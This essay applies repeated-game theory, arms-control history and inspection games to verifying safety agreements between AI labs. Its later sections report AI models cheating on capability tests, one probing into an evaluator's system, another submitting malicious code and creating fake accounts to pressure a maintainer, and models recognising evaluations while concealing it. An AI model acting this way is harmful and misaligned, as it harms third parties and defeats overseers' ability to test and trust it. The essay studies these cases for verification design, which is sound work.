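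The 2 in the formula is the temptation to cheat, and halving it halves the loss. Evidence about who cheated also helps, because the labs can then make the suspect compensate the other lab instead of punishing both. A round of mutual defection cuts their combined payoff from 6 to 2, but it falls only to 5 if the suspect keeps the agreement for a round while the other lab skips its tests. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that sufficiently patient players can get close to full cooperation under noisy public monitoring if the signals distinguish one player's cheating from another's.

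### How often an alarm is false

A lab that hears an alarm naturally wants to know whether its rival cheated. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it depends on how common cheating was to begin with. If somebody cheats in a share c of rounds, the proportion of alarms that are false is

a(1 − c)/[a(1 − c) + bc]

Suppose an alarm goes off in 5 percent of rounds without cheating (a = 0.05) and 60 percent of rounds with cheating (b = 0.6). If cheating occurs in one round in a hundred, 89 percent of alarms are false. If it occurs in one round in ten, 43 percent of alarms are false.

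Real detectors have the same problem. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) sorts the jobs running on AI chips by the chips' own operating data. On undisguised jobs, it caught 98.9 percent of the jobs it was looking for and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 32. Even with such high accuracy, 97 percent of the flags would be false if one job in a thousand at a data centre were a forbidden training run. The paper adds that a regulator and a company renting out the chips would want different thresholds, because the regulator wants to catch every run and the company wants to avoid accusing its customers.

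In Green and Porter's cartel, deterrence works, so no firm cheats (c is zero) and every alarm is false. Whether to respond is therefore a separate question from whether the rival probably cheated. A lab that responds only when convinced of guilt will not respond to one alarm on its own, and a rival that knows this can cheat once without being punished. Repeated alarms quickly add up to strong evidence, however. If a lab starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that its rival is cheating in every round, three alarms in a row raise that to 95 percent.

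### Reviewing many rounds at once

This suggests judging several rounds together. Suppose the labs count alarms over ten rounds and punish only if there are three or more. Honest labs have a 40 percent chance of at least one alarm, but only a 1.2 percent chance of three or more. A lab that cheats in all ten rounds has a 98.8 percent chance of setting off at least three.

Occasional cheating is harder to deter. One cheat in ten rounds raises the chance of punishment only from 1.2 to 4.6 percent, so the punishment must take away about 58 points to cancel a gain of 2. Even permanent retaliation takes that much only from labs with a discount factor of about 0.975 or more. For labs that patient, the review is worthwhile because the agreement then yields 2.92 a round, above the ceiling of 2.82.

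It can beat the ceiling only because the labs don't learn the count until the ten rounds are over. If they heard each alarm as it sounded, a lab with a clean record after eight rounds would know that two more alarms couldn't trigger punishment, and it would cheat in the last two. Someone therefore has to withhold the results until the end, and a neutral intermediary could do this.

Pearce and colleagues reached this conclusion in general form. When players see each other's moves perfectly, faster reporting has the same effect as greater patience and always helps cooperation. When monitoring is noisy and the players are already very patient, faster reporting makes cooperation harder.

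Delaying punishment until a review lets a cheat keep its gains in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that have promised to pause AI development until a public review date but may secretly continue. Its basic calculation leaves out discounting and the possibility of a catastrophe before the review. Including them would weaken the deterrent effect of a late finding, so the governments would need more monitoring to prevent cheating. Waiting ten rounds for a review makes little sense if each round is a model release and the third release might decide the race, but it is much more plausible if each round is an hour of readings from a data centre.

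### Tests that limit false punishment

Statisticians have methods for judging evidence as it arrives, without fixing a review date. For the alarm above, the labs could keep a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 12 whenever the alarm sounds (0.6/0.05) and by 0.42 whenever it doesn't (0.4/0.95). While both labs are honest, the expected score stays at 1, since the rare large increases exactly offset the frequent small decreases. If the labs punish only when the score reaches 20, their chance of ever punishing wrongly is at most 5 percent, however long the agreement lasts, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. From a score of 1, a single alarm isn't enough to trigger punishment, but two close together are. A lab that cheats in every round from the start triggers it after 3.7 rounds on average.

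*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to repeated games. In its model, the players agree to randomise between actions in set proportions, and each sees only the action the other takes. For example, two labs might agree to open a random fifth of their training runs to inspection. Each can see which runs the other opens, but no single run shows whether the other is keeping to one in five. The players therefore test each other's record against the agreed proportions, and switch to permanent punishment once the evidence of a departure is strong enough.

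Their first design is an "anytime" test, which remains valid no matter when the players check it. It works like the score above, except that it estimates the rival's actual proportions as it goes, because nobody knows in advance how a rival will cheat. It caps both the chance of ever punishing an honest player and the average time needed to catch a cheat.

Under that limit, small cheats can go undetected for a long time. If a lab opens one run in ten instead of one in five, and the cap on false punishment is 5 percent, the formula's first term alone allows about 3,000 rounds before detection. This is a worst-case bound and detection may come much sooner, but the players must be patient enough to be deterred by a punishment that far away. The bound rises steeply as the cheating gets smaller, and very small cheats may never be caught, though by definition they gain little.

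The guarantee on detection covers only stationary cheating, in which a player cheats at the same rate in every round. A player can delay detection by complying at first. After ten quiet rounds, the score in the alarm example has fallen to about 0.0002, and a lab that then cheats in every round can expect to go undetected for about eleven rounds instead of 3.7.

Capitaine and colleagues address this with a second design, which divides the game into batches of equal length, compares each batch with the agreed proportions, and discards it before the next begins. A good record in earlier batches no longer offsets later cheating, and the test limits what a player can gain from any pattern of cheating, including patterns that change over time. The resulting strategy is also approximately subgame perfect, which means that following it, including its punishments, is close to a player's best choice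 after nearly any history.

But each batch carries its own risk of error, so the lifetime risk of false punishment is no longer capped. If honest players fail 1 percent of batches, they have a 63 percent chance of triggering permanent punishment within a hundred batches. Longer batches make errors rarer but give a cheat more time before anyone checks. Under the paper's bound, two players with two actions each who tolerate a gap of ten percentage points need batches of about 334 rounds to get the risk of error below 1 percent per batch.

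A lab worried mainly about a false accusation would want the anytime test. One facing a resourceful rival with time to study the test would prefer batches, ideally with something milder than permanent punishment at the end.

Either way, the test needs too many rounds to rely on model releases, which favours machine monitoring. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) already applies an anytime test to power-meter readings to detect training that a data centre disguises as running finished models. It catches most long disguised training runs within a day.

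### When each lab has its own alarm

The firms in Green and Porter's cartel all see the same price, so they all start a price war at the same time. Rival labs often have no such shared signal. Under private monitoring, each lab relies on its own logs, tests and sources, and doesn't know what the other has seen. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of the theory to this lack of shared information.

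Suppose each lab has a fairly accurate alarm for detecting cheating by the other, and the alarms' errors are independent. Both labs plan to cooperate until they hear an alarm. Lab A's alarm sounds in the first round. A expects lab B to be cooperating at that point, so it concludes that the alarm is false. Because the errors are independent, B's own alarm was almost certainly silent. If A punishes B, it starts a conflict that B isn't expecting, so A would rather say nothing and keep cooperating. But if A ignores its alarms, B can cheat without risk of punishment.

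Mailath and Morris describe a way around this that Takashi Sekiguchi found in 1997. Each player secretly randomises at the start between cooperating until an alarm and defecting throughout. An alarm might then be real, so players have a reason to act on it. This is an odd remedy for a safety agreement because it makes alarms credible by adding some actual cheating.

Mailath and Morris study monitoring that is almost public, where the players nearly always see the same signal, and show that even the small remaining doubt can undermine permanent retaliation. The earlier alarm example shows how, if the alarm sounds 84 percent of the time when both labs cheat. Lab A hears an alarm and starts defecting, 99 percent sure that B heard it too. Then A hears nothing for several rounds. Silence is 2.5 times as likely if A is cheating alone (40 percent) as if both are cheating (16 percent), so every quiet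 round makes it more likely that B missed the alarm and is still cooperating. After five quiet rounds A thinks this is about as likely as not, and after eight it is 94 percent sure. At some point A does better to go back to cooperating. A run of silence this long is rare, but it can happen however small the initial doubt, so permanent retaliation is not an equilibrium.

More lenient versions have a different problem. Suppose each lab forgives the first alarm it hears and retaliates permanently after the second. Lab A hears its first alarm after 200 quiet rounds, so the rule tells it to keep cooperating. But if B hears an alarm that A doesn't in one round out of 200, there is a 63 percent chance that B has already forgiven one alarm and is about to retaliate. A is then better off defecting first. Mailath and Morris find that this rule always fails when monitoring changes from public to almost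 public.

Rules with short memories survive occasional disagreements about what happened. If both labs respond only to the last four rounds, and disagree about one round in 200, their records match 98 percent of the time. But a longer record gives more accurate evidence about the rival's conduct, even though it also creates more chances for the labs' records to differ. Other work that Mailath and Morris cite found that, in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, restricting players to short memories sharply reduces the attainable payoffs.

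*Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It requires strategies to remain optimal across a range of high discount factors, which is reasonable when no lab knows exactly how patient its rival is. If the players' private signals are independent once their actions are fixed, only mutual defection meets this requirement in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation under private monitoring often relies on making players exactly indifferent between two actions, and a slight change in patience removes that indifference.

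Cooperation is still possible in principle without direct communication. Sugaya (2011) proved a folk theorem for this case under private monitoring, provided the players are patient enough and each has enough different signals. The players use long review phases and pass messages through their actions. Companies in a testing agreement can communicate directly, so they would have little reason to rely on this method.

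### What communication restores

If the labs share their private signals, both can act on a common record. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, constructed equilibria in which players volunteer their observations, and used them to prove folk theorems. Their leading example is secret price cutting, where a firm can't see its rivals' prices and has to guess them from its own sales.

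Honest reports are hard to get. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, observes that a player doesn't want to make a report that will trigger a sanction against its own interests. Lab B may have good evidence against lab A and keep quiet because the agreed response is a war in which B would also lose. Compte also found that delaying reports can reduce the losses from deterrence, for much the same reason that the ten-round review works better when nobody knows the count.

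A third player makes honest reporting easier. If labs B and C both watch A, the agreement can be designed so that punishing A doesn't require a report from everyone and B's report about A doesn't affect B's own payoff. B then has no reason to lie. Compte proved a folk theorem for three or more players but obtained no similar result for two, although two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome. Awaya and Krishna (2019) write in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that both of the 1998 folk theorems need at least three players, so neither covers two labs monitoring each other.

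Awaya and Krishna show how unverifiable reports can help sustain cooperation, including between two players, when patience is fixed and monitoring is poor. Suppose two labs agree to measure how dangerous a model is, and neither can see how hard the other works. If both do the work, their results will be similar. A lab that skips it has to invent a result without knowing what the other found, so the two reports will probably differ. The labs compare the reports by combining them into a score, and a low score makes punishment more likely. This works only if the signals the labs observe agree more closely when both make an honest effort than when one cheats. Communication doesn't help if cheating makes the signals agree more.

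Reports can also make punishment unnecessary. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) studies cartels whose members tell each other their sales before reliable figures come out. When one firm has sold more than expected, the members can shift market share back to the others instead of starting a price war. Similarly, a lab that found it had accidentally broken a testing agreement could report the violation and offer its rival extra access.

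All of these results are about making collusion work. Awaya and Krishna note that antitrust laws in many countries restrict communication between firms because it can help them collude.

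## When the parties disagree about whether a violation occurred

Sharing evidence doesn't end a dispute if the parties interpret it differently. They may disagree because the measurement is uncertain, the rule is unclear, or the accuser won't show its evidence. The United States had a long argument of each kind with the Soviet Union or Russia. The first was over the size of underground nuclear tests, the second over a radar in Siberia, and the third over a cruise missile. Better instruments helped a great deal with the argument about nuclear tests but hardly at all with the one about the radar.

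### Measuring a nuclear test from another continent

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the limit to bargaining inside the American government. The head of the arms control agency wanted 75 kilotons, Nixon offered 100, and the secretary of defense insisted on 150. Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the negotiators allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, in what became known as the "whoops" clause.

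Each side planned to check the other with seismometers. An explosion sends waves through the Earth, and analysts convert their height at many distant stations into an average magnitude. They then work back to the yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + bias correction

The United States estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests from their seismic waves, using a formula fitted to its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, so it transmits the waves strongly. Without a correction, a Soviet test looked bigger than a Nevada test of the same size.

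Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The American values of A and B are classified, but if B is 0.8, a magnitude that is too high by 0.24 doubles the estimate, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like 300. In 1965, American scientists set off an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT in Alaska, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

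The size of the correction became a political question. After the Carter administration introduced a correction in 1977, Soviet tests that had seemed to be around 300 kilotons counted as compliant. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the government was explaining away violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that the charges of Soviet violations were false and came from ignoring the geology.

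In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Congress's technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, examined the evidence in the *Executive Summary* of their 1988 report on seismic verification. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All the estimates fell within the scatter expected if both countries had complied.

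Yield estimates still vary somewhat even when the formula is right. The government usually described its estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate 95 percent of the time. At that accuracy, a 150-kiloton test has a 21 percent chance of being estimated at more than 200 kilotons. If the uncertainty falls to a factor of 1.3, the chance drops to less than 2 percent.

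Random error and bias need different remedies. Analysts can reduce random error by combining methods. Three independent methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5. A cheat also can't plan around random error, because it doesn't know whether the next reading will be too high or too low. But combining methods doesn't remove a bias that they share. To remove that bias, somebody has to measure an explosion of known size at the site itself.

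The treaty provided for an exchange of calibration data, but only after both countries had ratified it. Some senators refused to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. The data that might have reassured them therefore remained unavailable until June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

The United States and the Soviet Union got out of this circle by measuring each other's nuclear tests. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable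 into a hole beside the bomb and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. Engineers calculate the yield, to within a factor of about 1.3, from how fast the cable shortens and the properties of the rock.

Ronald Reagan said after the experiments that they should allow the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). The Office of Technology Assessment had already pointed out that seismometers could do about as well once the site was calibrated, without foreigners attending every test. The final agreement provided for both methods. The Senate approved it unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed in December, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last test.

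Van der Vink and Paine believe the main issue was that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used uncertainty about the seismology to hold off a complete ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, since his employer, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had arranged its own seismic stations with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But their theory does explain why the argument lasted so long after scientists had identified the bias, because measurement can't settle a dispute if one of the parties doesn't want it settled.

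### A radar whose purpose mattered

In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inland and faced across Soviet territory. But the treaty made an exception for radars that track objects in space, and the Soviet government said this was one.

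The dispute was over the radar's purpose. Nobody contested its location, size or orientation, but a radar of this kind can track both satellites and warheads. The Americans inferred the purpose from the site, and a State Department *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* maintained that the radar's location and orientation made it a significant violation.

Some Soviet officials privately agreed. One wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. In public, their government continued to say that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and it accused the United States of violations too. An internal Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, cited a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, and Soviet spokesmen also objected to one the Americans planned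 at Fylingdales in England.

In 1987 the Soviets let American visitors tour the Krasnoyarsk radar site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested this might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. The Soviets later offered to turn the radar into a space research centre, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international staff. The United States wanted the radar demolished, and by August 1988 it was calling new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until that happened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

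Gorbachev wanted such an agreement, and he gave in. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019), his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state in September 1989 that the radar was for early warning and had been built inland for convenience and to save money. A month later Shevardnadze called it an "open violation" in a public speech, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Workers began dismantling the radar in 1990.

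The Americans were right about the violation, but if Shevardnadze's account was true, Moscow was not preparing a nationwide missile defence, which was the more frightening explanation. Better satellite photographs could not have established either point. A ban on all large inland radars, whatever their purpose, would have left much less to argue about, but both countries would have had to give up some legitimate space-tracking sites.

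### A missile the accuser would not name

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Obama administration began raising concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's body for such complaints, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016. Both sides aired their grievances and made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

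For more than three years the United States would not publicly name the Russian missile it believed violated the INF Treaty. A US official identified it as the 9M729 in November 2017. In reply, the Russian foreign ministry again denied a violation, offered to talk, and condemned American ultimatums, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

A year later the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained the charge in more detail in ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so either test could look legal on its own. To identify the violation,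 analysts had to show that both tests involved the same missile.

An intelligence agency has good reason to withhold such evidence, because describing a particular flight shows the other side which tests it can follow and how well. But while Washington withheld the details, Russia could complain that there was nothing specific to answer, and everyone else had to take the American government's word. Russia also accused the United States of violations involving armed drones, target missiles used in missile-defence tests, and land-based Mk 41 launchers (The Diplomat, 2018). These were mostly arguments about what the treaty covered, so unclear rules made the quarrel worse.

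The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Earlier disclosure might not have saved the treaty, since Russia conceded nothing after Coats gave details, but it would have let other governments judge the accusation years sooner.

### Settling disputes in private

The United States and the Soviet Union expected arguments about compliance when they signed the SALT I agreements in 1972, which were the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. So they created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from the two countries met at least twice a year in Geneva. It dealt with possible violations and with "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Under its regulations, neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

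Much of what outsiders know about its early work comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing that the government soon declassified. The United States had raised eight issues and the Soviet Union five. The table shows some of them.

| Issue | Why the parties could disagree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos | They could hold missiles or launch-control posts | American intelligence came to accept the Soviet explanation |
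| Soviet SA-5 air-defence radar | It might be recording a missile test or practising missile defence | The Soviets denied a breach, and the activity soon stopped |
| Soviet SS-19 missile | The two sides had never agreed on what made a missile "heavy" | Negotiators wrote a definition by weight into the next treaty, SALT II |
| American shelters over missile silos | They kept out the weather and also blocked the view of Soviet satellites | The Americans denied hiding anything but made the shelters almost 50 percent smaller |
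| Net over a Soviet test silo | The Soviets said the rule on concealment did not apply | They removed the net anyway |

In the disputes over the SA-5, the shelters and the net, the accused party changed what it was doing without admitting fault, which it could do because the complaint was private. There was also one plain breach, in 1976, when the Soviet Union missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers and said so before the Americans raised the matter. The Soviets promised to finish by 1 June and, at American insistence, to hold new missile submarines back from sea trials until then. They kept both promises.

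The SA-5 case eventually produced a better rule. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", which left room for argument about what a radar was doing. In 1985 the commission agreed that neither side would launch strategic missiles towards a test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. Each side could then check whether a launch had happened while the equipment was on, without having to guess why.

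Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, both told the senators that privacy had made the commission effective, though they were judging their own work. Graybeal said it let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the agreement was "coming unglued". He knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising a complaint. He also wanted complaints raised early, because delay breeds suspicion and may encourage the other side to see what it can get away with.

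When disputes are settled in secret, outsiders can't tell a real settlement from a complaint that was quietly dropped. Buchheim admitted that he had no complete answer to people troubled by the secrecy, although the government informed several congressional committees of specific understandings. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* stressed the political side of the process, in which the President made the final decision. A President who has staked his reputation on an agreement has a reason not to pursue evidence of a violation.

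The commission also did much worse in the next decade. American officials had raised the Krasnoyarsk radar there by 1985 (Gertz, 1985, *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*), and the dispute lasted another four years. Part of the difference is probably how hard it was to put things right. A net is easy to take down, but at Krasnoyarsk the Soviets had to demolish a building 30 storeys high, and in the INF dispute Russia would have had to give up missiles it had already deployed. Private talks between labs should likewise work better for disputes over a badly configured test account than over a finished model that one of them should not have trained.

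### Why two honest labs can report different scores

An AI agreement might require extra safeguards for any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Suppose lab A gives its model one attempt at each test attack and finds that it succeeds 5 percent of the time. Lab B gives the same model 50 attempts and counts a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, B's success rate is

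1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

Two labs can test the same model correctly and still disagree, with lab A reporting that it is weak and lab B that it is dangerous. The gap between their results can grow further if lab B gives the model better tools, allows it more computing time or switches off its safeguards. Evaluators call this work of drawing out a model's capabilities "elicitation".

More testing would make each lab's number more precise, but the two numbers would still differ. The labs have to agree beforehand on the number of attempts, the tools, the budget and what counts as success. The same problem arose with the SS-19, when both sides knew the missile's size well enough but had no common definition of "heavy".

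Measurement still matters because models sometimes succeed on tests by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found models cheating in its capability tests and built a monitor to catch them. It treats the number of cases the monitor catches as a lower bound. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a cyber test so that it was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system.

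Even investigators who are cooperating can disagree about what a test showed. In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved, or the newer models might have noticed that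 they were being tested. Two rival labs would have had a strong incentive to choose the explanation that suited them.

### Models that recognise a test

In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It did not necessarily behave differently in all of those cases. In Anthropic's own audits, investigators looked inside the model and found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

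*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. If that holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are.

This is a bias, like the one from the rock under Kazakhstan, except that it makes the suspect look innocent. Repeating the test a thousand times doesn't remove the bias. It only measures more precisely how the model behaves when it suspects a test. To correct the bias, testers have to suppress the suspicion inside the model and see what changes. Reading what the model writes isn't enough. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for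 AI companies, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internal workings. Unlike the rock under a test site, which stays the same, each new model may react differently, so evaluators would need this access for each one.

Parties can also dispute bad behaviour in a test. A lab whose model attacks someone during a rival's evaluation can say that the model knew the victim wasn't real. Mythos 5 did often reason that its targets were simulated, but when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even when the model appears to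 think it is in a simulation.

Rival labs could write that advice into their agreement by requiring an investigation whenever a model misbehaves in a test, whatever the model believed. They could then act without first settling that question. Good behaviour is harder to handle with a rule, because a clean result from a model that suspected it was being tested doesn't prove the model is safe, however the agreement is worded. For those cases, the labs need better measurement.

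### Testing or copying

A lab that tests a competitor's model thoroughly sends it many questions and keeps the answers. So does a lab that practises distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The competitor's logs show which accounts asked what and when, but not what the lab did with the answers.

As at Krasnoyarsk, both sides can see the conduct but disagree about its purpose, so more detailed logs will only partly resolve the dispute. A ban on "excessive" use would cause the same disagreement. The labs would do better with limits that both can check, such as named accounts, registered sets of questions and a maximum number of queries. A lab that exceeds the maximum would then have broken the agreement, whatever it intended.

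Graybeal thought clear, shared definitions were essential, but he warned the senators that the other side can learn from a precise limit how to design around it. Under a cap of 100,000 questions, a would-be copier knows how many answers it can safely collect. Labs would probably also want a general ban on training on each other's outputs, even though it is harder to check.

A lab might still catch a competitor copying its model, for instance by planting unusual phrases in the model's answers and later finding them in the competitor's model. It would then face the same choice the United States faced over the 9M729. If it shows the phrases, the competitor can filter them out next time, and if it keeps them secret, others have to take its word for the accusation. Before anyone makes an accusation, the labs would have to agree on how much evidence an accuser must show and who gets to see it,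 because more accurate detection and clearer rules don't resolve this problem.

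## What inspection costs, and what it gives away

An inspector rarely has the resources to check everything, and a party that knows what the inspector will skip can cheat there without being caught. Game theorists took up this problem in the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned studies of it. Their models became known as inspection games. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring in *Inspection games*.

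### Why both sides randomise

Suppose lab A can inspect lab B's computing records each month. A loses 1 point for each inspection, which always uncovers a secret training run in time to stop it. If A misses a secret run, B gains 2 points and A loses 10. If A catches B, B loses 6 points as a penalty. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | Lab B complies | Lab B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A inspects** | −1, 0 | −1, −6 |
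| **Lab A does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

No fixed choice is stable here. If A inspects every month, B complies and A is wasting its money. If A then stops inspecting, B starts to cheat, and A has to inspect again. The only equilibrium is one in which neither lab can predict the other. Lab A inspects with a probability p that makes cheating worth exactly nothing to B:

2(1 − p) − 6p = 0, so p = 1/4

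Lab B cheats with a probability q that makes an inspection worth exactly what it costs A:

10q = 1, so q = 1/10

If A inspected less than a quarter of the time, B would always cheat. If A inspected more often than that, B would never cheat, and A would save money by inspecting less.

The inspection rate equals B's gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. Raising the penalty from 6 to 18 therefore lowers the rate from 25 percent to 2/20, or 10 percent. But B still cheats in one month out of ten, because B's cheating rate depends only on A's costs. Since A inspects less often, the share of months with undetected cheating rises from 7.5 to 9 percent. Lowering the cost of inspections does reduce cheating. If an inspection cost half a point, B would cheat in only 5 percent of months.

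A larger penalty becomes much more useful if lab A can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If the agreement binds A to inspect 26 percent of months, chosen at random, B loses by cheating, so it complies every month, and A's average loss falls from 1 point to 0.26. With the penalty at 18, inspecting 11 percent of months is enough. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. It is a good reason to write the inspection rate into the agreement, because an inspector free to choose the rate will be tempted to save money once everyone is complying.

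The random choice also has to surprise the people being inspected. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the model to Munich's public transport, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In equilibrium, the operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, which is 5 percent for a 3-euro fare and a 60-euro fine. In this model a larger fine also reduces cheating, because the operator keeps the money, and the fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus suggests they didn't in Munich partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

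Avenhaus also allows for false alarms. If an inspector can only choose whether to run a fixed, fallible test, full compliance is not an equilibrium. The inspector can restore compliance by always testing and announcing beforehand how strict the test will be. The best choice is the lowest false alarm rate at which cheating brings no gain.

Some agreements limit the number of inspections instead of charging for them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) covers an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the other side can count. Suppose lab A has one visit to use over two months, with the gain at 2 and the penalty at 6 as before. Once A has used it, B can cheat freely. A should therefore use the visit in the first month with probability 1/5 and otherwise save it for the second. B then expects 0.4 points whether it cheats in the first month or waits and cheats in the second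 only if A has used its visit. If A commits to this schedule, B complies while a visit remains and cheats afterwards. Labs that agree on a quota would do well to save at least one visit until the agreement ends.

### What the inspector learns besides compliance

In these models, inspection harms an honest party only through false alarms. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that honest states usually have more to lose, because an inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They think this risk deters states from allowing inspections, and that the budget for inspections is negligible next to the cost of weapons or war.

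An agreement with inspections therefore has to let inspectors see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their own government would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. If deterring cheating requires more access than that limit allows, no agreement is possible.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each lab's payoff is 3 a month under an agreement and 1 in a race, and inspections deter lab B only if they catch at least 25 percent of cheating. What lab A learns from inspecting B raises A's payoff in a race to 1 + 4d, where d is the share of cheating its inspectors catch. A then keeps the agreement as long as d is no more than 50 percent, so any level from 25 to 50 percent works. If inspections reveal more and the payoff is 1 + 10d, A would break the agreement at any level above 20 percent. B would then refuse any inspections strict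 enough to deter it, because they would reveal too much.

In Coe and Vaynman's full model, rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing except compliance. However tempting it was to cheat, the inspected side could allow enough inspection to make cheating certain to be discovered. Fear of cheating alone would then not explain why arms control is rare.

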